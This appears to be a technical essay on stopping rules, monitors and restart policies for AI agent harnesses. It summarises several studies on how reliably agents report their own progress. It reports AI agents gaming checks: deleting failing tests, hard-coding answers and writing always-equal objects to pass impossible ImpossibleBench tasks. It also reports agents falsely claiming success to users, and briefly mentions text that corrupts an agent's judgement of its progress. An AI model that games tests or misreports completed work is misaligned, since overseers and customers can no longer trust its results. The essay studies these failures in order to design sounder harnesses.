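A progress measure is useful only if it is hard to raise without real progress. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, a monitor for command-line agents, counts an agent as making progress if its session log has grown or has a newer timestamp. This can detect a process that has hung, but not an agent that keeps acting while stuck. A watchdog timer that the harness resets after every step has the same limitation.

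The same weakness can affect measures that look more objective. An agent can raise the *share* of tests that pass by deleting a failing test, and the *number* that pass by adding trivial ones. Counting passes on a fixed list of tests avoids both problems, as long as the harness keeps its own copy that the agent can't edit. An agent can exploit a badly chosen measure without intending to cheat, because if it tries hundreds of changes, some will eventually raise the number, and the harness will then let it continue.

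For the migration, the harness should count the distinct records that pass the original validation rules, using a query run from an account that the agent can't modify. An agent could still raise this count by copying the easy records first and leaving the hard ones, but the easy records are part of the job, so copying them is still progress.

Even a measure this strict will stay flat while the agent explores. Suppose record 6,201 is the only bad one in its batch of 100, and the agent doesn't know which record it is. It can test half the batch, keep the half that contains the bad record, and repeat. The number of suspects falls from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so the agent needs at most seven tests to find the long surname. During those tests, the number of validated records stays at 6,200. A harness that allowed only five steps without a newly validated record would halt the agent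 just before it found the cause.

In this case, the number of suspects can serve as a second measure, because it can only fall and the harness can check each test. Most exploration has no such count. An agent looking for a bug may read 30 files before it makes a useful edit, but it can also keep reading files without making progress. It may also have to take a module apart, causing 12 passing tests to fail for a while before they all pass again. For such work, the engineer can base the watchdog's timeout on the longest period without measured progress in trial runs that eventually succeeded.

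## The agent's own judgement that it is finished or stuck

None of these detectors uses the agent's own report, but an ordinary run ends with that report. The model either stops calling tools or calls a tool that means "done". Hard limits and stall detectors are a backstop for runs in which the model does neither.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks to find out what decides whether the loop continues. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on something the model generates. In three (LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify and Semantic Kernel), ordinary code decides. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, gives a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than at random, so the counts don't show how common each approach is among frameworks in general.

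The 13 frameworks mostly rely on one of three signals, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Signal | Frameworks that use it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reply with no tool call | OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Agent SDK, LangChain | The agent announces its next action without taking it, and the run ends |
| A call to a "done" tool | smolagents, Google's ADK | The agent calls the tool too early |
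| A set phrase in the reply | CAMEL, AutoGen | The agent forgets the phrase, or quotes it while explaining something else |

The first signal also doesn't distinguish an agent that has finished from one that is stuck. When a model in OpenHands replies with text and no tool call, the platform gives the run the status "finished", which its source code defines as having completed the current task. The platform's stall detector sets a separate status for stuck runs. So if the migrating agent writes "I can't work out why record 6,201 fails" and calls no tool, OpenHands records the run as completed.

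### Success claimed after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success when they have failed. It covered 9,876 published runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. In 1,730 of these runs, the final state of the database or device was wrong. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message, using search patterns for phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled" or "I'm unable to". People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

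| Domain | Failed runs | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failed runs. Across all three domains, there were 616 false claims of success and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. That rate is tolerable for some jobs but far too high for work on a customer database that nobody checks afterwards.

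In telecom, the simulated customer can check the result independently, and Advani suggests that this may be why false claims are so rare there. Telecom is only one domain, and it differs from the others in other ways too. Still, the explanation makes engineering sense, because a false claim is more likely to be noticed when someone is about to test it.

In AppWorld, a set of tasks with email, payment and shopping apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent wrote an entry, it wrote "success" in 75.8%. This figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o. It excludes runs where the agent stopped without reporting, and two agent designs that always write "success".

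Language models did poorly at detecting false successes when Advani had five of them judge another model's transcripts on τ²-bench, using several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, but false successes contain such messages too. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, which is good enough to choose which runs a person should inspect but not to replace a database query.

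### Progress reports during the task

A harness could ask for more than a single signal at the end. If the agent reported its stage throughout, the harness could stop a run that had finished or leave one alone that was halfway through. Wang and colleagues tested whether such reports are accurate by adding one instruction to τ²-bench. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

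- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: it is about to act and has changed nothing yet.
- POST_OBS: something has changed, but the task isn't done.
- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

To score a tag, they needed to know the true stage without relying on the model. They derived it as follows:

1. A program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment.
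2. If the benchmark's conditions hold, for example a minimum connection speed, the stage is COMPLETED. Twenty tasks also require a transfer to a human, so in those the agent must have made the transfer.
3. If something has changed but the conditions don't hold, the stage is POST_OBS.
4. If nothing has changed, the program accepts either of the first two tags, because the environment can't distinguish them.
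5. Only then does the program read the model's tag.

An audit found that an early version of the second step left out the transfer and so counted those twenty tasks as complete from the first message. A company that writes its own completion check can make the same kind of error, so it is worth testing the check on an untouched environment, where it should fail.

Eleven models ran the full set of 114 telecom tasks. Four nearly always left out the tag. The other seven included a tag in at least 93% of the messages that needed one, but the tags' accuracy depended heavily on the stage. The table shows the share of correct tags for five of the seven.

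| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra* | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

*After removing a JSON wrapper from the replies.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were almost always right before they acted and almost always wrong once work was under way. The newer models did much better mid-task and worse after completion. Claude Opus 5 fits the newer pattern, scoring 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% after completion on the 106 tasks for which Wang and colleagues report its results. The models ran with different reasoning settings, and some with a different simulated customer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer model.

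For a stopping rule, whether an agent understates or overstates its progress matters as much as how often it is wrong. Among the five models that were weakest mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong but readable mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed. The remaining 10% to 18% claimed completion, and a harness that acted on them would have stopped with the work unfinished. When the three models that were accurate mid-task gave a wrong tag after completion, it always named an earlier stage, so a harness waiting for COMPLETED would have kept those agents running with nothing left to do.

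Some of these late errors may come from a different interpretation of "completed". After transferring a customer to a human, GPT-6 Astra never used the COMPLETED tag in 18 messages, perhaps because the customer's problem was still unsolved. On the other tasks, it never used the tag before the customer had confirmed that things worked. A careful support worker might also wait for that confirmation. Wang and colleagues identified these confirmations by keyword and don't claim to know the cause. A specification can avoid the ambiguity by defining completion as a state of the environment.

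The scores in the table depend on a parsing fix described in its footnote. GPT-6 Astra put every reply inside a JSON wrapper, which the original parser rejected, so it scored 0% at every stage. Removing the wrapper gave the figures above. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies, and removing the wrapper raised its mid-task score from 28.6% to 42.3%. A model upgrade can therefore break a marker-based stop even if the agent's judgement hasn't changed. The harness should raise an alarm when it can't read a report, because treating the report as "not finished" would remove the stop condition.

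Accurate reports and successful work also came apart. GPT-5.5 completed one task although both of its mid-task tags still said READY.

### The same reports in a scripted task

In a real conversation, nobody controls when the agent reaches each stage. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, in which the history is a fixed script and the model writes only the next reply. It has twelve scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Once the meeting has been moved, the model should tell the user that the notification comes next and end its reply with the tag for unfinished work. A program sets the correct answer before the model replies.

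| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

Six of the seven models in the main test reported much better at the end than before it. The models often failed by leaving out the tag or going straight to the next tool call, and most of the failures were not wrong judgements. Sending the notification at once might suit the user, and it is a failure only for a harness that needs the report. When the instructions asked only for a marker in the final reply, nine models complied 99% of the time. Models can evidently produce a stop signal on request, but this is a different skill from knowing whether the work is done.

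Several simple remedies did little. Stating the true stage in the prompt didn't generally close the gap, and a reminder at the end of the prompt added at most 9.3 percentage points. When the agent was waiting for information and had forgotten the tag, it gave the right answer to a direct question about the stage 98% of the time. But when six models that had wrongly reported completion were asked the same question, all 820 answers repeated the error, so asking an agent "are you sure?" doesn't serve as a second check.

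Wang and colleagues removed the tool that an agent needed for its next step and added a note that another system would handle the step. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the user's task was still unfinished. Because of the note, a model could reasonably have read "completed" as "nothing left for me to do". But a follow-up varied the two changes separately and found that removing the tool increased false claims on all eight models tested, averaged across runs with and without the note. The same could happen when a detector refuses a repeated call and lets the run continue. For example, an agent running a migration may announce that the migration is complete after losing access to its conversion tool.

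### How the stop signal changes the result

Wang and colleagues also ran eight models on complete two-step tasks under different stop rules, and checked the environment to see whether both steps had happened.

| Stop rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when the agent reports completion or leaves out the stage tag | 40.8% |
| Hand control to the user when a reply has no tool call | 53.8% |
| Continue until the environment shows completion | 81.1% |

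Under the first rule, missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs, and premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The second rule avoided both problems, but in 45.5% of runs the agent sent a message when it should have acted, and control went to a user who had nothing to add.

Much of the third rule's gain came from the wording of one message rather than from checking the environment. When the agent paused early, the harness told it that the task wasn't complete and that it should use default values for anything it didn't know. Without the permission to use defaults, the completion rate was 40.8%, the same as under the first rule. The permission let the agent continue without an answer to the question that had stopped it. It wouldn't help the stalled migration, where no default value makes the surname fit, and in a riskier task it could lead an agent to guess when it should ask. The instructions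 given to the models also differed between rules, so the figures compare whole set-ups rather than the stopping rules alone.

### Tasks that cannot be done

In all of these tests, the task had a solution. An agent with an impossible task has to recognise this and stop, though it may be under pressure to produce a passing result anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from two collections of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, by altering the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test requires 5, or one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating.

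GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the simpler LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. The models cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- They recorded how often the test had called a function, and returned a different answer the second time.
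- They hard-coded the answer to the exact case in the test.

The effect of the prompt's wording depended on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%.

Giving the agent a way to end the run had a larger effect. In the main experiment, the agent had an instruction to stop but no action that would end the run. The harness answered each failed submission with the errors and required the agent to continue, for up to ten submissions. Zhong and colleagues then added an exit that ended the run at once if the agent submitted the text "flag_for_human_intervention". On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's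 rate changed much less. Performance on the normal, solvable tasks dropped only slightly, so the exit seems to have caused few false stops.

The cheating rate counts only runs that passed. An agent that tried to cheat and failed counts as honest, and so does one that kept submitting sincere attempts until the limit. So 9% doesn't mean that GPT-5 raised the flag in the other 91% of runs. All the models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the lesson is easy to apply to a harness. The migrating agent, which can't make record 6,201 pass, should have a "report a problem" tool that ends the run instead of returning another validation failure and a request to try again.

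### Permission to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar exit for risky instructions using ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, such as a bank account or a smart lock. Its 144 scenarios contain harmless requests that leave out something important. In one, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

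Each of the twelve model configurations ran under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely, unless it could first gather that information safely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results differed widely between models.

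| Model | Safety without quitting | Safety with explicit instructions | Change in helpfulness | Runs that quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. Most of the open models rarely quit, and their small gains in helpfulness bring the average loss closer to zero. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and remained as helpful as before. Its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so many of the runs it abandoned would probably have gone badly anyway.

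This result can't show how often the instruction causes a false stop, because ToolEmu's scenarios are designed to be risky. An agent that always quit immediately would get a perfect safety score. Bonagiri and colleagues also note that a clarifying question would often be better than quitting, and that they tested only one simulated environment. They didn't test what happens after many failed attempts, so we don't know whether an agent that quits over an ambiguous Bitcoin address would also give up by its fortieth conversion script.

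### Stopping too late

A newer test, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addresses false stops with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse the other or ask for clarification. For the migration, the two jobs might be identical except that in one, the new database lacks a field that the instructions require. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

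The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to do the tasks, which suggests that a generally better model won't necessarily be better at stopping. Each model tried each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks, but three reviewers each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

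Liu and colleagues also describe a failure that is easy to miss if you read only the agent's final message. A user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and accurately reports that it couldn't rebook. Its judgement was sound but came after the irreversible step. To catch this, Liu and colleagues check the record of tool calls as well as the message. In the migration, an agent could delete the old customer table and only then conclude that the new one can't hold the data.

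### How much weight to give the agent's judgement

The best argument for letting agents stop themselves is that they often have information no detector has. The migrating agent may read in the documentation that the new column holds 30 characters, and know that it has no permission to change the column. It can then stop after one failed batch, whereas the progress watchdog would not stop it until the timeout. A market analysis or a literature search may have no completion test, so the agent's judgement is the only one available until a person reads the result. The experiments with exits also show that letting an agent stop can prevent harm with little downside.

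However, the agent's judgement is least reliable when a harness most depends on it. The misunderstanding that causes a stall can also lead the agent to believe it is doing well, and the 820 repeated errors suggest that asking the agent again won't help. The accuracy of its judgement also changes with the stage, the model and even the format of the reply. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that text an agent reads can corrupt its judgement of its own progress.

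These arguments don't conflict, because the harness can rely on some reports more than others, depending on the consequences if they are wrong. If the agent wrongly reports that it is stuck, the company loses some time. If it wrongly reports success, the error may go unnoticed until a customer complains. If it wrongly reports that it needs only a little longer, the stall continues.

A harness for the migration could therefore treat the three reports differently:

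- **"I'm stuck" or "this can't be done":** The harness halts the run, brings the databases to a safe state and passes on the agent's reason. Someone should later check a sample of these runs, because some models give up on tasks they could have finished.
- **"I'm done":** The harness runs the completion check. If it fails, the agent gets the result and perhaps two more attempts, after which the run ends as unfinished. Without that cap, the harness would have the kind of unlimited retry loop that Hou and colleagues found. If no check exists, the record should say "reported complete, not verified".
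- **"I'm making progress":** The harness logs the report but doesn't extend any limit or reset the stall timer.

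## When a further attempt is no longer worth its cost

Suppose the migrating agent has failed validation fifty times and proposes one more change to the conversion rule. The change costs a few cents and might work, but the same was true of the previous fifty. Whether to allow it depends on how much those failures have lowered the chance of success and what success is worth.

### A stopping rule

The calculation needs four numbers:

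- *q* is the probability, before the run starts, that the agent can solve the task at all.
- *h* is the chance that a single step solves the task, if the task is solvable.
- *V* is what success is worth compared with stopping. If an engineer would otherwise do the job for $40, *V* is $40.
- *c* is the cost of a step.

If the task is solvable, the agent fails *n* steps in a row with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If it isn't, the agent fails every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is solvable after *n* failed steps is:

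*pₙ = q(1 − h)ⁿ / (q(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − q)*

The next step succeeds with probability *pₙ* × *h*, so its average value is that probability times *V*. The harness should stop the run when this falls below the cost of the step:

*pₙ × h × V < c*

Take a task with *q* = 0.6, *h* = 0.05, *V* = $40 and *c* = $0.20.

| Failed steps | Probability that the task is solvable | Average value of the next step |
|---|---|---|
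| 0 | 0.60 | $1.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | $0.95 |
| 20 | 0.35 | $0.70 |
| 40 | 0.16 | $0.32 |
| 50 | 0.103 | $0.207 |
| 51 | 0.099 | $0.198 |

The rule stops the run after 51 failed steps, when the next step is worth slightly less than the 20 cents it costs. The agent has spent $10.20 by then, but the calculation leaves that out because the money can't be recovered whether the run stops or continues.

The same four numbers show what other limits would cost, averaged over many such tasks.

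| Stop after | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 38% | $3.14 | $12.26 |
| 51 steps | 56% | $6.30 | $15.94 |
| 100 steps | 60% | $10.39 | $13.47 |
| 500 steps | 60% | $42.40 | −$18.40 |

A hard limit of 500 steps would ensure that every run ends but would still lose money, because the agent would use all 500 steps on each unsolvable task. Any limit between 40 and 65 steps loses at most about 32 cents per task compared with the best limit, so rough estimates of the inputs are often good enough.

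### Why one step ahead is enough

The rule considers only the next step, which is enough in this model. Every failure lowers *pₙ*, so each later step is worth less than the one before it and costs the same. Once the next step loses money on average, all the steps after it do too, so taking ten more steps can't be worthwhile either.

This argument fails if later steps are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose an agent has to read ten files before it can make an edit that has a 60% chance of fixing a bug. Reading a file alone never fixes anything, so the rule would stop the agent before it read the first one. But all eleven steps together cost $2.20 and are worth $24 on average. Applying the formula to complete attempts, from reading the first file to testing the edit, solves this problem. The seven-test search for the long surname, described earlier, would count as part of one attempt.

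The model also assumes every attempt has a fresh chance of success. An agent that reruns the same conversion on the same surname has no such chance, but the formula would wrongly assign each rerun a 5% probability of success. A stall detector therefore still has to run alongside the rule.

The starting probability has a large effect on when the rule stops.

| *q* | Stops after |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 steps |
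| 0.6 | 51 steps |
| 0.9 | 86 steps |
| 0.99 | 133 steps |
| 0.999 | 178 steps |
| 1 | Never |

If *q* is exactly 1, *pₙ* stays at 1 however often the agent fails, so the next step is always worth $2 and the rule never stops the run. An engineer who is certain that the task is solvable could still stop the run by treating *h* as uncertain. If the 5% is a first estimate based on the equivalent of one success in 20 earlier steps, it falls to 1/(20 + *n*) after *n* failures, and the rule stops the run after 181 steps. But the company should take *q* from records of similar tasks, because if it uses the agent's own confidence, the most overconfident agents will run longest.

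### Adding expected harm

So far, a step costs only what the company pays for it. If a step can also do damage, the average damage belongs on the same side of the comparison. With *d* as the expected harm per step, the rule becomes:

*pₙ × h × V < c + d*

Suppose one step in 1,000 deletes data that costs $500 to restore. Then *d* is $0.50, each step costs $0.70 on average, and the rule stops after 20 steps instead of 51. If *d* were more than $1, the agent shouldn't start, because even the first step would cost more than the $1.20 it is worth.

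The harm per step, *d*, may also grow during a run, because a stalled agent tries its more sensible ideas first. The agent should then stop earlier, but looking one step ahead is still enough to decide when, since the net value of each step keeps falling. Estimating *d* is difficult because a company may have good records of what steps cost but none of how often they delete something important. For rare and irreversible actions, requiring approval is safer than relying on a guessed dollar figure.

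### Where the numbers come from

The model treats each task as either solvable or not, a simplification that matches some of the evidence. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, 45 some of the time, and 28 never. One failed run therefore doesn't prove that the agent can't do a task, but several failed runs are strong evidence that it can't.

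A company could estimate *q* as the share of similar tasks that its agent has ever solved. If successful runs take 20 steps on average, *h* is about 1/20.

How easy a task looks to a person is a poor guide to *q*. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. The 55 tasks that no agent solved took 12.4% of all the computation. Twelve of these needed at most ten changes in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. The best agent found the right file in all twelve. In ten, it misjudged where in the program's structure the fix belonged or how far it should reach. It usually treated a symptom instead of the cause, and an agent that misjudges a fix in these ways can keep producing plausible edits indefinitely.

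Sometimes one observation settles the matter. Once the migrating agent learns that nobody may widen the 30-character column, *q* drops to zero.

### Pooled and within-task prediction

The stopping rule uses only the number of failures. A monitor that analyses the agent's actions might detect sooner that a run will fail, and many published monitors appear to do so.

Researchers usually score such monitors by AUC (the area under the ROC curve). They pair each failed run with each successful one and calculate how often the monitor gives the failed run the higher risk, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The score depends heavily on which runs they pair.

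*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from the Django web framework. An agent tries each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A "monitor" that uses no information from the run itself assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the easy task and 0.9 to every run of the hard one. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs.

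| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Monitor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | Right |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | Wrong |

The pooled AUC, which uses all the pairs, is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90. The within-task AUC uses only the 18 same-task pairs, which are all ties, so it is 0.50. The monitor's scores show which task is harder but not which runs within a task will fail.

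In the larger collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.9% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC compared runs of different tasks or different models. A high AUC can therefore come almost entirely from recognising hard tasks. That helps a company decide whether to attempt a task or give up on it, but not whether to replace a run with a fresh one, because the task would be the same.

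### What the first part of a run reveals

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested within-task prediction on 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and agent framework. The monitors received only the part of each run up to a fixed number of tokens. One counted actions such as edits, tests and repeated commands. Another was trained only on pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task, so it couldn't score well by recognising hard tasks. A third, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, was tested on 32,406 runs.

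At 20,000 tokens, all three had a within-task AUC of about 0.50. By then, 87.5% of the runs still active in the largest collection had already run a test, and 32.8% had edited code. The table shows how the action-counting monitor performed in that collection.

| Tokens observed | Within-task AUC | Runs still active |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | Nearly all |
| 20,000 | About 0.50 | Nearly all |
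| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

In the other three settings, the score was still at chance at 40,000 tokens, so signs of failure appear late, after most of the money has been spent. Even at the end of a run, comparing the agent's edits with the known correct ones reached only 0.62, so part of the problem may be that runs on the same task look similar whether or not they succeed.

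Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found somewhat more signal for weaker agents. In SWE-agent runs with Llama 3 models, within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a separate collection of runs from 17 models, within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than strength, but the trend suggests that a monitor tuned on one agent may do worse on its successor.

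In simulations where many tasks shared a fixed token budget, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The exact threshold depends on the budget and the tasks. The early monitors tested in the same study scored between 0.50 and 0.55, well below that range.

Choosing which tasks to use the same budget on worked much better. With two million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks on average, against 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. The first policy was given each task's average token use in advance and success rates from another model, which a real company might not have. Still, most of the usable information was about the tasks.

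### Why failed runs are longer

A long run may be a sign that an agent is failing. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents and found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones and varied more in length. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents they studied, by between 14% and 112% on average.

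Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail more often on them, so failed runs tend to be longer overall. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps to 39.6 for failed ones. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

This second comparison is also flawed, because it compares different agents, and the better ones may be more thorough. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing runs by the same model on the same task. In their comparison, the length of the run so far had a within-task AUC of 0.502 to 0.503 during the first ten turns, which is no better than guessing.

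A long run is therefore mainly evidence about the task. Under the stopping rule, each failed step lowers the probability that the task is solvable, so a long run is a much stronger reason to consider giving up than to expect a new run to do better.

### What early stopping saves

Researchers have nevertheless reported useful savings from two systems. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) aimed to save energy when agents run locally on a laptop. Its program measures the model's confidence in its least certain words, the amount of text it writes at each step, and the overlap between consecutive steps. It reduced wasted energy by 15% to 20% and lost less than 5% of the successful runs.

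"Wasted" energy here means the energy used by all failed runs, including those that would have succeeded if AgentStop hadn't stopped them. Stopping runs too readily can therefore increase waste. The result also comes from favourable conditions, because the coding agent solved only 18.8% of its tasks, so most of the runs AgentStop could stop were going to fail anyway. AgentStop's AUC was 0.6 to 0.7, but this was measured across different tasks, so it may partly reflect their difficulty. For a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, AgentStop was no better than guessing.

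The second system, from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), uses a monitor called FailFast, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. It learned from each run's final outcome and from how many of the target tests the agent's partial work passed. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100. The table shows the savings at a threshold that let the monitor stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The fourth column is calculated from the reported alarm rates.

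| Model | Tokens saved by FailFast | Tokens saved by step count alone | Successes lost to FailFast per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 11.4% | 3.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 12.0% | 3.2 |

A rule based only on the number of steps achieved more than half of each saving. The rest may come partly from detecting signs of failure that appear later than those Srinivasan and colleagues looked for, and partly from recognising hard tasks. The reported figures don't separate the two.

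Whether FailFast's saving is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an average Qwen3.6-27B run costs $1. Over 100 runs, FailFast saves $20.40 and loses 3.2 successes, so it saves about $6.40 for each success lost. If a success is worth more than that, it is better to let the runs continue. Many tasks are worth far more than six times what the agent costs to run.

### Giving up or starting again

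After stopping a run, the harness can abandon the task or start a new run. Abandoning makes sense when further work on the task is no longer worth its cost. Restarting makes sense only if a new run is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget, which is the condition Shen and colleagues give.

A new run starts at a disadvantage because it has less budget left and has to explore the code again. Srinivasan and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs. At 20,000 tokens, their policy stopped the lowest-scoring half of the active runs and replaced each with another recorded run on the same task. Each pair of runs shared a budget of 75,000 tokens, so the replacement had 55,000 left.

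| Agent and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

Continuing solved more tasks than restarting and used fewer tokens on average. It was the better choice in 216 of 224 combinations of setting, budget, threshold and restart policy. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one restarting gained less than 0.01 percentage points and used 376 more tokens per task.

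Half of the 224 combinations used budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left too few tokens for almost any restarted attempt to finish. The stronger evidence comes from the two larger budgets, where continuing still beat restarting in 111 of 112 combinations.

The study also shows how a weak monitor can look useful. In the SWE-agent setting, restarting the runs with the lowest monitor scores solved 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number at random. But 1.75 of those points came from restarting more runs on hard tasks, where there were fewer successes to lose. Choosing the worse run on a given task added only about 0.24 points. Anyone testing a restart policy should therefore compare it with leaving the runs alone as well as with random restarts.

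### Keeping the work at a restart

All the restarts in that replay were cold, meaning that the new run received nothing from the old one. RestartSmart, the second half of the system built by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, passes on the old run's code edits but not its conversation, which might lead the new run into the same mistake. The edits arrive as a patch that is labelled as unverified and switched off at first, and the new run can inspect, apply or ignore it.

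The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B with a looser threshold, which allowed the monitor to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

| | No restarts | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 0 | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Wrongly stopped runs that then failed | – | 27.5% | 8.8% |

The edits helped mostly after false alarms, because when the monitor stopped a run that was going well, the new run could usually pick up the work and finish it. Part of the extra cost comes from waiting for a suitable moment to stop. After an alarm, the harness lets the agent make its next edit and stops it only once five steps pass without another edit. When the harness stopped runs immediately instead, it saved half-finished edits, and 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs then failed.

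This is compatible with the finding that continuing is better, because RestartSmart gives each new run a fresh budget, while Srinivasan and colleagues made both runs share one. The extra 5.2 successes per 100 tasks required the equivalent of 43.8 average runs, or about 8.4 runs for each success. That is reasonable only for valuable tasks.

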